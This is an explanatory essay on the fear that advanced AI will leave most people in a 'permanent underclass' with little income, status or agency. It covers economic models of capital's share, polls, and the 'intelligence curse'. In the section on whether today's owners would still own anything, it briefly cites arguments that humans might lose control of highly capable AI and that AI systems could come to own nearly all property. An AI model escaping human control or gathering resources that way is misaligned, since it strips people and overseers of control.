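# The fear that advanced AI will leave most people with low status and little agency

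## What exactly is feared, and by whom?

Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to make the world far richer also expect to dislike their own place in it. They worry that once machines do most of the work, a small group of owners will hold the wealth and power, while everyone else will have nothing to contribute and no way to rise. Since 2025, people have commonly called that majority the "permanent underclass". Software engineers, a US senator and people selling cryptocurrency have all used the phrase, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

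The fear includes poverty, but it also applies to people who aren't poor. For example, some years after machines learn to do accounting and nearly everything else, a forty-year-old former accountant might receive more each month from a public fund than her old firm paid her. She would have a good flat and excellent medical care. But nobody would need her to do any work, so if she and a million others went on strike, they would have nothing to withhold. Her income would last only as long as the government chose to pay it, and her one vote would be her only way of pressing it to continue.

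### Income, status and agency

The accountant lives after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Here it does so mainly by doing nearly all paid work. Full automation is the extreme case, where machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people.

A person with enough income may still lack status and agency. Status is the esteem and deference a person receives, measured against what others receive. Agency has a personal side, the power to direct one's own life, and a political side, the power to influence shared decisions. A hierarchy is a ranking of people by status, wealth or power that the people in it recognise. Economic growth can raise everyone's income at once, but not everyone's rank. Nor can it give everyone more of a positional good, which is something whose value to its owner depends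 on others having less of it, such as the best seat in the theatre.

People already lose some of these things while keeping others. A village priest may have high status on a tiny salary. A rich merchant in eighteenth-century France had money and often a good reputation, but for most of the century there was no national assembly in which he could use them. Retired people in today's democracies are a partial counterexample to the fear, since no employer needs them but politicians court them because they vote. However, they live among a majority who still work and pay taxes, which the accountant doesn't. Jasmine Sun's *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026) describes "full-time children" in China, young adults who can't find suitable work and whose parents or grandparents pay them to do housework and keep them company. They have an income and somebody values their presence, but the money comes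 from an older generation's savings, and Sun, a journalist, doubts that the arrangement lets them build wealth of their own.

### Four predictions under one name

Talk of a permanent underclass combines at least four predictions, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The best-known fear is that people will lose the ability to move between wealth classes. Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, describes its believers' theory that people have a limited time to build wealth, because once AI and robots can fully replace human labor, everyone will stay in the class they are in that day. People born without property move up mainly by selling their labor. If machines do the same work better for less, those people lose that route, and only ownership brings in income. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have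 argued a version of this at length. The prediction also assumes that governments won't redistribute much and that fortunes will stay intact over time.

A second group would worry even if everyone got an equal cheque, because they expect most people to lose influence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the news site Axios in 2025 that democracy's balance of power rests on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value" (quoted in Sun). If people no longer create that value, they lose the leverage. The writer Rudolf Laine made a related argument in a widely read 2024 essay. The accountant's comfortable flat doesn't address this fear, which is about who decides whether she keeps it.

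Some writers predict that unequal access to AI will divide people into castes. *Escape the Permanent Underclass* argues this using subscription prices. Someone who doesn't get full use out of a $20-a-month account won't learn enough to justify one at $200, and someone who isn't juggling several at $200 won't earn enough for the $20,000-a-month research agent that OpenAI was planning to sell. People need each level to reach the next, so on this view those who start late never catch up. Other writers expect the gap to open through enhancement, the raising of human abilities beyond the normal range by genetic selection, drugs, implants or similar means. Amodei was also writing about ability when he used the word "underclass" in an essay of January 2026. Sun reports that he warned of an unemployed or very badly paid class of people with "lower intellectual ability", which would grow as AI overtook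 more of the population.

The fear of falling behind people with better AI tools and the fear of being stuck at one's current rank apply to different futures, or at least to different periods. Skill with AI tools is worth paying for only while human work still earns something. Under full automation, someone who had mastered the $20,000 agent would be as redundant as someone who had never used AI, and would be better off only if they had bought shares in the meantime.

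Finally, some people expect competition for status to replace useful work. If machines can make everything that can be made, positional goods will still be scarce, and people who once took pride in being useful may spend their days trying to outrank one another. This could happen even if incomes were perfectly equal. It is in tension with the prediction that ranks will freeze, because people mostly compete for positions they think can change hands. Both could be true if wealth froze and competition moved to looks, games, followers and whatever else was left, but that is a further assumption that needs its own evidence.

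### Older versions of the idea

Accounts of the word "underclass" usually start with the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal. In the early 1960s, he used it for Americans who were unemployed, unemployable or underemployed, and who were drifting hopelessly apart from the rest of the nation. Sun connects the term's early popularity with factory workers who lost out in the postwar automation boom.

Many American journalists and some scholars later came to use "underclass" for the supposed behaviour of poor people, such as crime, drug use and long reliance on welfare. The sociologist Herbert Gans objected that the word had become a racial code, and William Julius Wilson, whose books had done much to spread it, switched to "ghetto poor". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* still uses the behavioural sense. It denies that AI itself will produce such a class, but argues that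 the proposed remedies, a universal basic income or a jobs guarantee, could recreate on a larger scale the underclass that worried Americans in the 1990s.

Most people who talk about AI and the underclass mean something closer to Myrdal's sense, in which people belong to the class because the economy has no use for them. The Marxist sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that employers depend on workers because they exploit them, whereas the wealthy would lose nothing if the underclass disappeared. In his account, members of the underclass can't stop production, so their only remaining power is to disrupt other people's lives through crime and violence. Wright was describing American cities in the late twentieth century, but his account is still one of the clearest statements of what losing economic leverage would mean.

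The British sociologist Michael Young was more interested in humiliation than in the poverty Myrdal described. His satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958) is written as a history from 2034, when Britain sorts everyone by intelligence and effort. The lower class can't blame birth or bad luck, as people at the bottom of earlier societies could, because the tests were fair, and many of its members come to think of themselves as inferior. They also lose their leaders, because schools promote workers' clever children into the elite. The book ends in revolt. An AI underclass might escape this sense of inferiority, because if machines outdo everybody, being outdone reflects little on any one person. But in Amodei's version the less able fall first, so they would still face it during the transition.

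The historian Yuval Noah Harari comes closest to the accountant. In *Homo Deus* (2016) he wrote of a "useless class" of unemployable people, alongside a small elite with upgraded bodies and minds. Harari thought a rich enough economy could probably feed and house this class without difficulty. He was much less sure what would keep its members occupied, and suggested drugs and computer games.

### How the phrase spread

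The current phrase did not come directly from any of these authors. The social media analytics company Pulsar traced its path online in *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* (2026), which reports that "permanent underclass" had long appeared in scattered forums as shorthand for inequality, with no particular tie to AI. During 2025, technologists and business leaders began applying it to AI in conversation, internal emails and group chats, often as a joke. Later that year Kyle Chayka wrote about this usage in the *New Yorker*, and the phrase reached people outside the industry.

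Chayka connected the phrase "permanent underclass" with an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had predicted in 2024 that AI models would soon do the work of AI researchers. Pulsar notes that Aschenbrenner seems never to have used the phrase in public. His essay is mostly about the speed of AI progress and its consequences for national security, so his readers largely drew the conclusion about an underclass themselves. In an early reply, *AI might be creating a 'permanent underclass'*, the *Guardian* columnist Van Badham argued that the replaceable people were the makers of the tech bubble.

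The fullest reporting is Sun's essay, which the *New York Times* ran on April 30, 2026. According to her notes, it took two and a half months and more than 50 interviews with technical researchers, economists and policy people. She opens by claiming that most people she knows in the AI industry "think the median person is screwed" and have no idea what to do about it. She heard versions of this from engineers and investors, and from people who want to speed AI up as well as people who want to slow it down. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told her that his peers see this year as their last chance to take part in innovation. Her industry sources were gloomier in private than on the record, and several would speak only anonymously.

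How many of them believe it? In an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?* (2026), Sun called the idea "a meme and a hyperbole" in many ways and said she would not describe it as the sincere belief of most people in Silicon Valley. She found a weaker belief nearly everywhere: that AI will, by default, increase inequality and make it harder to move up. She also thinks that the joke changes what people do, since workers in their twenties tell her they have to take a certain job to escape the permanent underclass. (The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that this choice between joining the elite and being left behind is a false one.)

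Fifty interviews, drawn partly from a reporter's own circle, are good evidence that people talk this way but weak evidence of how many mean it. Sun also infers that the executives' warnings about jobs were not marketing, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toned them down as their companies prepared to sell shares to the public. That seems plausible, though executives who raised alarm to attract attention would also tone it down once it started to cost them money. Sincere warnings can still be wrong, and Sun suspects that AI engineers overestimate how easily other jobs can be automated, because they generalise from programming, where examples to learn from are plentiful and a computer can check the result.

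By the summer of 2026 the phrase "permanent underclass" had spread beyond the industry. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote on June 3 that tech executives were predicting one, and called for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centers. Pulsar also found people using the phrase, without reference to AI, when they had failed to lock in low mortgage rates, and found cryptocurrency promoters using it as a reason to buy.

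### Who holds the fear

The people who use the phrase "permanent underclass" most are not poor. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, wrote in a much-shared 2026 post that roughly 10,000 people at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, while others earning under $500,000 a year could work their whole lives and never be able to. Das said that young people especially bring up the permanent underclass, and Moneywise remarked that a six-figure earner who expects to join it could sound like a joke. These workers' fear is of little use as evidence about income, but it is quite revealing about rank, since they are comparing themselves with colleagues who got rich, and their pay doesn't protect them from that comparison.

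Economists are more divided, and their concerns are usually narrower. Sun reports that most of them do not expect a permanent underclass, and that most economic research supports the milder conclusion that mass automation would weaken workers' bargaining power and reduce the labor share, the part of national income paid for work. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia and Anthropic's research institute, suggests that no human job is safe in the long run once AI can outperform people at everything. David Autor of MIT, by contrast, expects new industries to appear, as they have before.

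The clearest figures on public opinion come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a survey of 3,488 American adults in June. Pew asked whether AI would lead to more jobs or fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, with "will not make much difference" and "not sure" as the other options. 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% said more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same period. General unease has grown more slowly of late. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, then to 52% in 2026.

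Americans also doubt that they will share in the gains. In a May 2026 poll of 1,549 adult citizens (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 64% thought it unlikely that AI would create economic gains that benefit everyone (YouGov, 2026). In June, the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people in the workforce. *AI at Work* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026) reports that 51% said AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, while 6% said most or all of the benefit would go to workers.

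Question wording affects such numbers considerably. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, although the size of the gap varied with the answer options. In *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, pessimists lead by 39% to 18% on a question about AI's long-term impact on society, but optimists lead by 44% to 41% on a question about the "future development" of AI.

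A bigger gap in this evidence is that no question covers whether people expect to lose status. Blue Rose Research came closest in March 2026 with another question, which asked 6,594 people how the government should protect Americans from AI job losses. 54% wanted it to make sure of new jobs and 17% wanted direct payments. Respondents may have preferred jobs because they want to be useful, or simply because they chose the larger income, since the first option promised "good-paying jobs" and the second only enough money for basic needs. There is a little more evidence on agency. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to make it a priority to protect workers and to keep AI under human control, but people can want this without fearing that they will lose their own say.

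Critics of the phrase say it mainly expresses the worry of people who are already doing well. Sun partly agrees. She told Truex that the anxiety is so prominent now because highly educated people never expected to be at risk of joining any underclass. When her essay spread on Instagram, one of the two most common replies was that America already has an underclass and tech workers were only now noticing. The critics seem right about the phrase, but worry about work is, if anything, more common among people with lower incomes. YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried about AI replacing jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that 53% feared a job loss in their own household, spread fairly evenly across age, gender and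 education.

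## Would full automation freeze people's economic rank?

Trammell and Patel made the most detailed economic case for a permanent ranking by wealth in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow across generations because rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns on their savings. Like most economists, they think Piketty misread the past, but they expect his model to fit a world in which machines do all the work. They don't forecast when that world will arrive.

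### How capital could take nearly all income

Capital means everything productive besides labor, such as a barber's chair and scissors. Falling returns on capital slow Piketty's spiral. If rich people keep buying hammers while the number of workers stays the same, each extra hammer earns less and each worker earns more, because there are more hammers per worker. The owners may even earn less in total from their larger stock of hammers, depending on how easily hammers can replace workers.

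Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Economists call capital and labor gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one, and gross complements, like left and right shoes, when it is below one.

The usual formula for an economy of this kind is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

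Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labor, and a sets the weight of capital. In a competitive market each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. Differentiating the formula gives a return on capital of a(Y/K)^(1−ρ) and a wage of (1 − a)(Y/L)^(1−ρ). Multiplying the first by K and the second by L gives the total income of each side, and dividing one total by the other leaves:

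capital income ÷ labor income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

The exponent ρ is positive only when σ exceeds one, and then more capital per worker means a larger share of income for owners. When σ is below one, ρ is negative and the owners' share shrinks as they accumulate capital. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes the older Cobb–Douglas function. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that the owners' and workers' shares never change in that function.

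For example, suppose capital initially earns a third of all income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold while technology stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Capital's share of income afterwards | Wages, as a multiple of the starting wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 1.0 |

With an elasticity of 2, workers earn four times as much as before, but their share of income falls from 67% to 17%. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a fuller model, where more AI capital lowers workers' share of income whenever the elasticity between AI and labor exceeds one, but lowers wages only when that elasticity exceeds about three. In the model's main case, a 10% larger stock of AI raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%. Workers could therefore keep getting richer while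 falling further behind the owners of capital.

Trammell and Patel think the elasticity has been below one so far. They cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the US. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. And if machines could already multiply without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently sped up growth, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries. Trammell and Patel say Piketty's only contrary evidence was that the capital share dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when both had relatively little capital. They point out that both countries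 regulated capital unusually heavily at the time.

However, the US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official figures given in *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). This could mean that machines have already become substitutes for workers, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in the capital share comes from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs.

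None of this evidence is very informative about AI in particular. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) notes that existing estimates concern traditional capital, which mostly needs people to run it. Robots that could build, repair and supervise other robots would not need people. If machines can do everything, the elasticity is above one almost by definition, so this part of the argument depends on whether full automation arrives and hardly on the historical estimates.

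### From a high capital share to fixed ranks

A high capital share makes incomes unequal because people own unequal amounts of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held their wealth as shares in one fund that owned all the capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as wages shrank as a share of income.

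Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. AI companies have no use for modest houses, so company shares should gain much more value. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at 0.95, though they offer that number as an illustration and don't derive it. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

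Two households might live fairly similar lives today, each earning $60,000 a year in wages. One has $50,000 in savings and the other has $1 million, and both earn 5% interest. Their incomes are $62,500 and $110,000, a ratio of 1 to 1.76. If wages vanish, their incomes fall to $2,500 and $50,000, a ratio of 1 to 20, even though the poorer household still has all its savings.

The poorer household's income would depend on the return. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5% under full automation, and at 50% that household would have $25,000 a year. The ratio would still be 1 to 20, and it would stay there indefinitely if both households kept saving the same fraction of their income at the same return.

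Trammell and Patel expect the ratio of rich households' wealth to poor households' wealth to grow, because rich people tend to save more and invest better. Suppose a household with $1 million earns 8% a year and saves 80% of that, while one with $50,000 earns 5% and saves 40%. The richer household's wealth then grows by 6.4% a year and the poorer one's by 2%, so the ratio doubles about every 16 years. After fifty years, the richer household has $22 million and the poorer one has $135,000.

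Unequal returns are a bigger barrier to catching up than unequal saving. If both households earned 5%, and the poorer one saved 80% of its income while the richer one saved 40%, the poorer one would catch up after about 154 years. At a 50% return this would take only 19 years, so high returns can speed up mobility as well as inequality. But if the richer household earns 8%, saves 80% and can keep doing both, the poorer one never catches up at 5%, because its wealth would grow more slowly even if it saved all its income.

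Trammell and Patel have some evidence that the best investments are becoming harder for small savers to reach. The share of US corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Much of these firms' value lies in secret technology, so small investors can't judge what a share is worth, while large ones can pay for research. But Trammell and Patel concede that AI might make it easier to value such firms or to pool small savings. This seems to be one of the weaker steps in the argument. If small savers got the same returns as everyone else, the gap might hold steady or grow more slowly.

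### What would stop people from moving up

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Many of them can now expect to build wealth by working, but without wages they would have nothing to save.

New companies also change people's economic rank. When a young firm grows quickly by taking customers from older ones, its founders and early employees get part of the gain, so it doesn't all go to those who were already the biggest investors. If AI systems found and run companies, those systems will be a form of capital, and their owners will collect the founders' share too.

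In an economy without wages, inheritance would matter more than upbringing. Parents now pass on knowledge, habits and genes that affect what their children earn. Without wages, a child's position would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they handed over. An heir who wasted a fortune could never earn it back, and Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending too fast. Longer lives would also delay inheritance, for many people until old age.

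The same argument extends to countries. Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, because they could import equipment and methods that made their underused workers more productive. If production no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose this way of catching up, and each country's relative income would stay roughly in line with the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would help a few, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income.

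Even so, the ranking would not be completely fixed. People could still rise by taking large risks. Trammell and Patel advise anyone who cares about their relative position to do this, but warn that most who try will go bust. People could also fall by spending their capital. Most of the movement would probably be downward.

### The people who are rich twice over

*The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) raises a similar worry by looking at who is at the top today. Branko Milanović, an economist who studies inequality, coined the word "homoploutia" for being rich in both labor and capital income. The paper counts people as homoploutic if they are in the top tenth of the population by labor income, capital income and total income. About 3% of people in the US qualify. If labor and capital income were unrelated, about 1% would be in the top tenth for both by chance. In Mexico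 the figure is below 1%, because the rich there mostly don't live on salaries, and successful doctors and lawyers own too little capital to qualify.

The American share has risen since the early 1980s, at nearly the same pace as income inequality, while mobility between generations has fallen. This pattern fits an obvious mechanism, though it doesn't prove that the new class caused the fall. Highly paid people buy assets, and their families then have two sources of income, each of which protects them if the other fails. Milanović and Gilman (2026) put the average capital income of this class at $20,548 a person, or more than $80,000 for a family of four, in *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of their essay. By contrast, 60% of American households have negligible income from capital.

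They expect AI to end the arrangement in which the same people get the best jobs and much of the investment income. By their figures, a homoploutic family that lost its salaries would keep its $80,000 and be comfortable, though no longer near the top. A young surgeon with student debt and no portfolio would lose the salary that would have paid for one.

Milanović's solo essay, *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, describes the society that might follow. A "surplus population" without work is at the bottom, and the state keeps it quiet with a lifelong benefit and cheap entertainment. Service workers whom AI can't yet replace are one step up, earning low to moderate wages and fearing that they will join the surplus population. The homoploutic rank above them and can use their present incomes to buy into the most profitable industries. Perhaps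 thousands of extremely rich people are at the top.

Milanović's society is as unequal as Trammell and Patel's but much less stable. He expects AI to destroy the value of much existing capital, leaving some former capitalists poor because they owned the wrong companies. The very rich may also fight one another, as the oligarchs of post-communist Russia did, and some may recruit the unemployed as followers. He also allows that new technology could raise capital income in the middle of the distribution, in which case a higher capital share need not make incomes more unequal. This is a serious objection to the idea of a freeze, because an owner's rank is safe only if the particular things he owns stay valuable or if he owns a little of everything.

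### Would the labor share really fall to zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht replied to Trammell and Patel in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (January 2026). He accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income, even to 70% or 80%, but doubts that the share will reach 100%. He sees two ways for labor's share to fall to zero, and thinks both require demanding conditions.

One is that machines become perfect substitutes for people, so that no task remains in which humans have a comparative advantage. Albrecht says labor would then be worthless no matter how much capital there was. In the CES formula, however, the wage under perfect substitution stays where it started (bottom row of the table), because a worker still adds as much output as before. The worker's share shrinks, but only because capital keeps growing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a similar result for an economy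 in which computing power can do all valuable work. Wages there approach the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person, and the labor share approaches zero as computing power expands, even if people still do some of the work. Fortune (2026) describes this as wages decoupling from economic growth.

The other route, found in Restrepo's and Piketty's models, is for capital to grow without limit. Albrecht's objection to this route is better. People will keep adding capital only while the next machine earns enough to cover its own loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% of its price a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that level, perhaps because land or energy runs short, accumulation stops and labor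 keeps some share of income.

The 33% hurdle probably overstates the difficulty. Old chips lose value because the same money now buys better ones, which also make it easier for the next investment to be profitable. Still, Albrecht is right that capital's share can rise without reaching 100%, and whether it does matters for mobility. In the example of the two households, capital initially provides 30% of their combined income. Suppose their holdings grow tenfold, to $500,000 and $10 million, while each still earns $60,000 in wages. Capital's share is then 81%, and their incomes are $85,000 and $560,000, a ratio of 1 to 6.6. That society is very unequal, but the poorer household can still save from its wage.

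### How low could wages go?

Trammell and Patel think wages could be very high under full automation, even as the share of income that goes to wages disappears. Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. In an essay for the research group Epoch AI, he guesses that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence (the minimum a person needs to stay alive) by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125.

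Barnett treats AI that can do any job as a huge addition to the workforce. In a Cobb–Douglas economy, Y = AL^aK^b, the wage is aAL^(a−1)K^b, where A stands for technology and a is now labor's exponent. More workers lower the wage, and more capital or better technology raises it. With exponents of two-thirds for labor and one-third for capital, wages would fall by about 42% if AI multiplied the workforce by ten while physical capital, such as factories and roads, only doubled. A 71% improvement in technology would offset that fall. Barnett thinks such an improvement is quite possible, since AI would also do research, and expects innovation to hold wages up for many years.

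He thinks productivity can't keep growing indefinitely. Even 1% annual growth would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, which seems physically impossible. When innovation slows, land and energy become the limits, as farmland was before the industrial revolution. Wages could not stay below subsistence for long then, because people starved and labor became scarcer. AI workers need only electricity and hardware, so wages could fall to the cost of running them, which could be less than the price of a person's food. People would still have useful work to do because of comparative advantage, but it might not pay enough to feed them.

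Barnett says his probabilities are guesses, and they concern only wages. He thinks people may live well on investments, welfare and charity. But wages below subsistence would hurt people's rank more than stagnant wages would, because households with small savings would have to spend them on food and could not rebuild them. In the long run he describes, the people at the top would also change, as owners of land and energy gained at the expense of owners of machines. Trammell and Patel likewise expect natural resources to earn nearly all income eventually, but only once robot factories and solar panels have filled the world.

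### Would today's owners still own anything?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds the whole picture implausible for a different reason. In *AI and the Human Condition* he calls it odd to suppose that AI could do everything and yet remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they kept control and goods became abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably. (He also expects people to go on paying for things that humans make.)

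In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the premises, but lists several premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Humans must keep owning most capital, they must invest sensibly while surrounded by much better minds, and somebody must enforce property claims of unlimited size. He argues that if the law let AI systems own property, they would end up with nearly all of it because they would invest better than people. Differences in wealth among humans would then not matter much.

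Trammell and Patel do discuss one large change to property, the heavy tax on capital that they favor as a remedy. They also name wars among the shocks that have reset inequality in the past, and suggest that AI might make the world stable enough to prevent them. How long fortunes last depends heavily on whether that is right. If the yearly chance of a war, revolution or confiscation that wiped out large fortunes were only 1%, a fortune would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and almost none of surviving a thousand years. That makes predictions about which families will own distant galaxies hard to believe. But the same odds give a fortune a 61% chance of lasting fifty years, and ranks fixed for that long would be effectively permanent for someone who is thirty when the jobs disappear.

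Thompson's doubt is therefore a stronger reason to think the ranking won't be permanent than to think people at the bottom will be all right. When property law breaks down, whoever has power decides who gets what, and people who own little and do no work may not have much power.

### If automation is only partial

Full automation might take decades or never happen. In an analysis for the *Financial Times*, Adam Shaw (2026) thinks talk of a permanent underclass is probably exaggerated but could contain some uncomfortable truth. He describes a labor market that splits in two.

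Shaw cites research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, which found that automation can raise a job's pay by taking over the simple parts, because the remaining work requires more expertise. It can also lower pay by taking over the difficult parts, because more people can do what is left. Shaw expects people whose knowledge machines can't replace to get large raises, while displaced workers compete for low-skilled jobs and push down wages for those already doing them.

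He also cites a study of patents from the early 2000s. For each dollar of value a new invention added, 30 cents went to workers and 70 cents to profits, and most of the workers' share went to employees who were already well paid. The study shows how firms tend to divide such gains, but it covers only ordinary inventions, so firms may divide the gains from advanced AI differently.

Lower pay can limit mobility by discouraging training. Workers on low incomes already invest less in their skills, and they have even less reason to train if the jobs within their reach pay less. Shaw adds that when parents' wages fall, their children's skills tend to suffer. Pay gaps between workers could therefore carry over to their children, even if machines never take all the jobs.

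Some of the best evidence on AI at work, however, suggests that it helps less skilled workers catch up. *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (Leigh 2026) describes a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of more than 5,000 customer-support agents. An AI assistant raised productivity by 15% overall and by around 30% among less experienced and less skilled agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with six months' experience without it. In a separate randomised experiment, access to AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers.

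These results count against the first half of Shaw's account, at least for people who keep their jobs. They are weaker evidence about pay, because if a beginner with an assistant can match a veteran, the employer may stop paying extra for veterans. Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and politician, expects AI to narrow the gaps between workers and still make society more unequal, because automation raises the return on wealth and a few companies may own the models that everyone else needs. He finds the evidence on entry-level jobs mixed. US payroll data show signs of slower hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI, while studies from Denmark and Australia find little sign that AI is responsible.

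The AI boom could also hold wages back before machines replace many workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing. Data centers employ very few people for the money they cost, so demand for labor is lower than it would otherwise be. Krugman expects this to slow wage growth and possibly even reduce real wages, but probably not to cause mass unemployment.

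Slower wage growth alone can reduce mobility considerably. If the earlier household with $50,000 reinvests all its interest at 5% and saves a tenth of its $60,000 wage, it reaches $1 million in about 39 years, roughly a working life. On half the wage, it needs 46 years. With no wage, it would need 61 years and would have nothing to live on in the meantime.

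## Could people be well provided for and still lose agency?

The accountant's comfort depends on a government that no longer needs her work. Governments and employers have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed them. Much of the fear about losing agency is that full automation would end that need.

### Why being needed has mattered

Governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms depend on workers, so people can put pressure on them by threatening to strike, leave or refuse orders. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and put Wolfgang Kapp at the head of a new German government. A general strike cut off the city's water, power and trains, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and he gave up within a week.

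Such threats may be one reason ordinary people can vote. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, follows the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. Two other economists, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, put more weight on divisions within the elite. They argued that much of Britain's elite wanted more voters because politicians would then have to offer public services, such as sanitation, instead of favours to a few. If they are right, the power to strike did less to bring about democracy than people with this fear assume.

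Rudolf Laine applied the idea of leverage to AI in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. Laine supposes that AI does nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. People with money could then buy results more easily. At present, a rich investor who wants a scientific breakthrough has to identify someone with rare talent and persuade them to work on the project. If the best researcher is an AI system, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies.

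People without money would lose their main source of power at the same time. Laine lists ways outsiders have changed the world, such as founding companies, doing science and spreading ideas, and expects AI to make nearly all of them harder. He thinks politics might be affected least, because most voters probably want human politicians.

In the essay, Laine worries mainly that AI would weaken society's incentives to care about people, while making those already in power more effective and harder to remove. He grants that governments could afford a basic income for everyone, but doubts they would always have a reason to pay it. Many readers took the essay as advice about saving, or as a complaint about inequality of the kind that Trammell and Patel later modelled, so he added a note to say that neither was the main point.

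### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Laine (2025) developed the argument in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They give three reasons why states treat people better than they did a few centuries ago: liberal ideas spread after the Enlightenment, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and since the industrial revolution states have needed educated and fairly free citizens to be strong. AI would add to the wealth and affect the ideas in some complicated way, but it would remove the need for educated citizens. Drago and Laine don't measure how much each reason has contributed, though their conclusion depends heavily on it.

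Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI brings in the money instead, only the second reason remains. Their example is teachers. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but that won't keep schools funded if the parents have no income and the state has no use for skilled workers.

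Drago and Laine expect governments to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and the firms that use AI. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest that when rich countries' budgets begin to look like those of the oil states, the "intelligence curse" is taking hold. This test is useful because anyone can check it, but it would show only that governments' incentives had changed, not that governments had acted on them.

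### What oil states show

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse than others in the long run. Krugman calls that idea familiar but controversial, and it is mostly about economic growth. The claim more relevant to agency is that rulers who live on oil money have less reason to answer to their citizens, because they don't need tax revenue from them.

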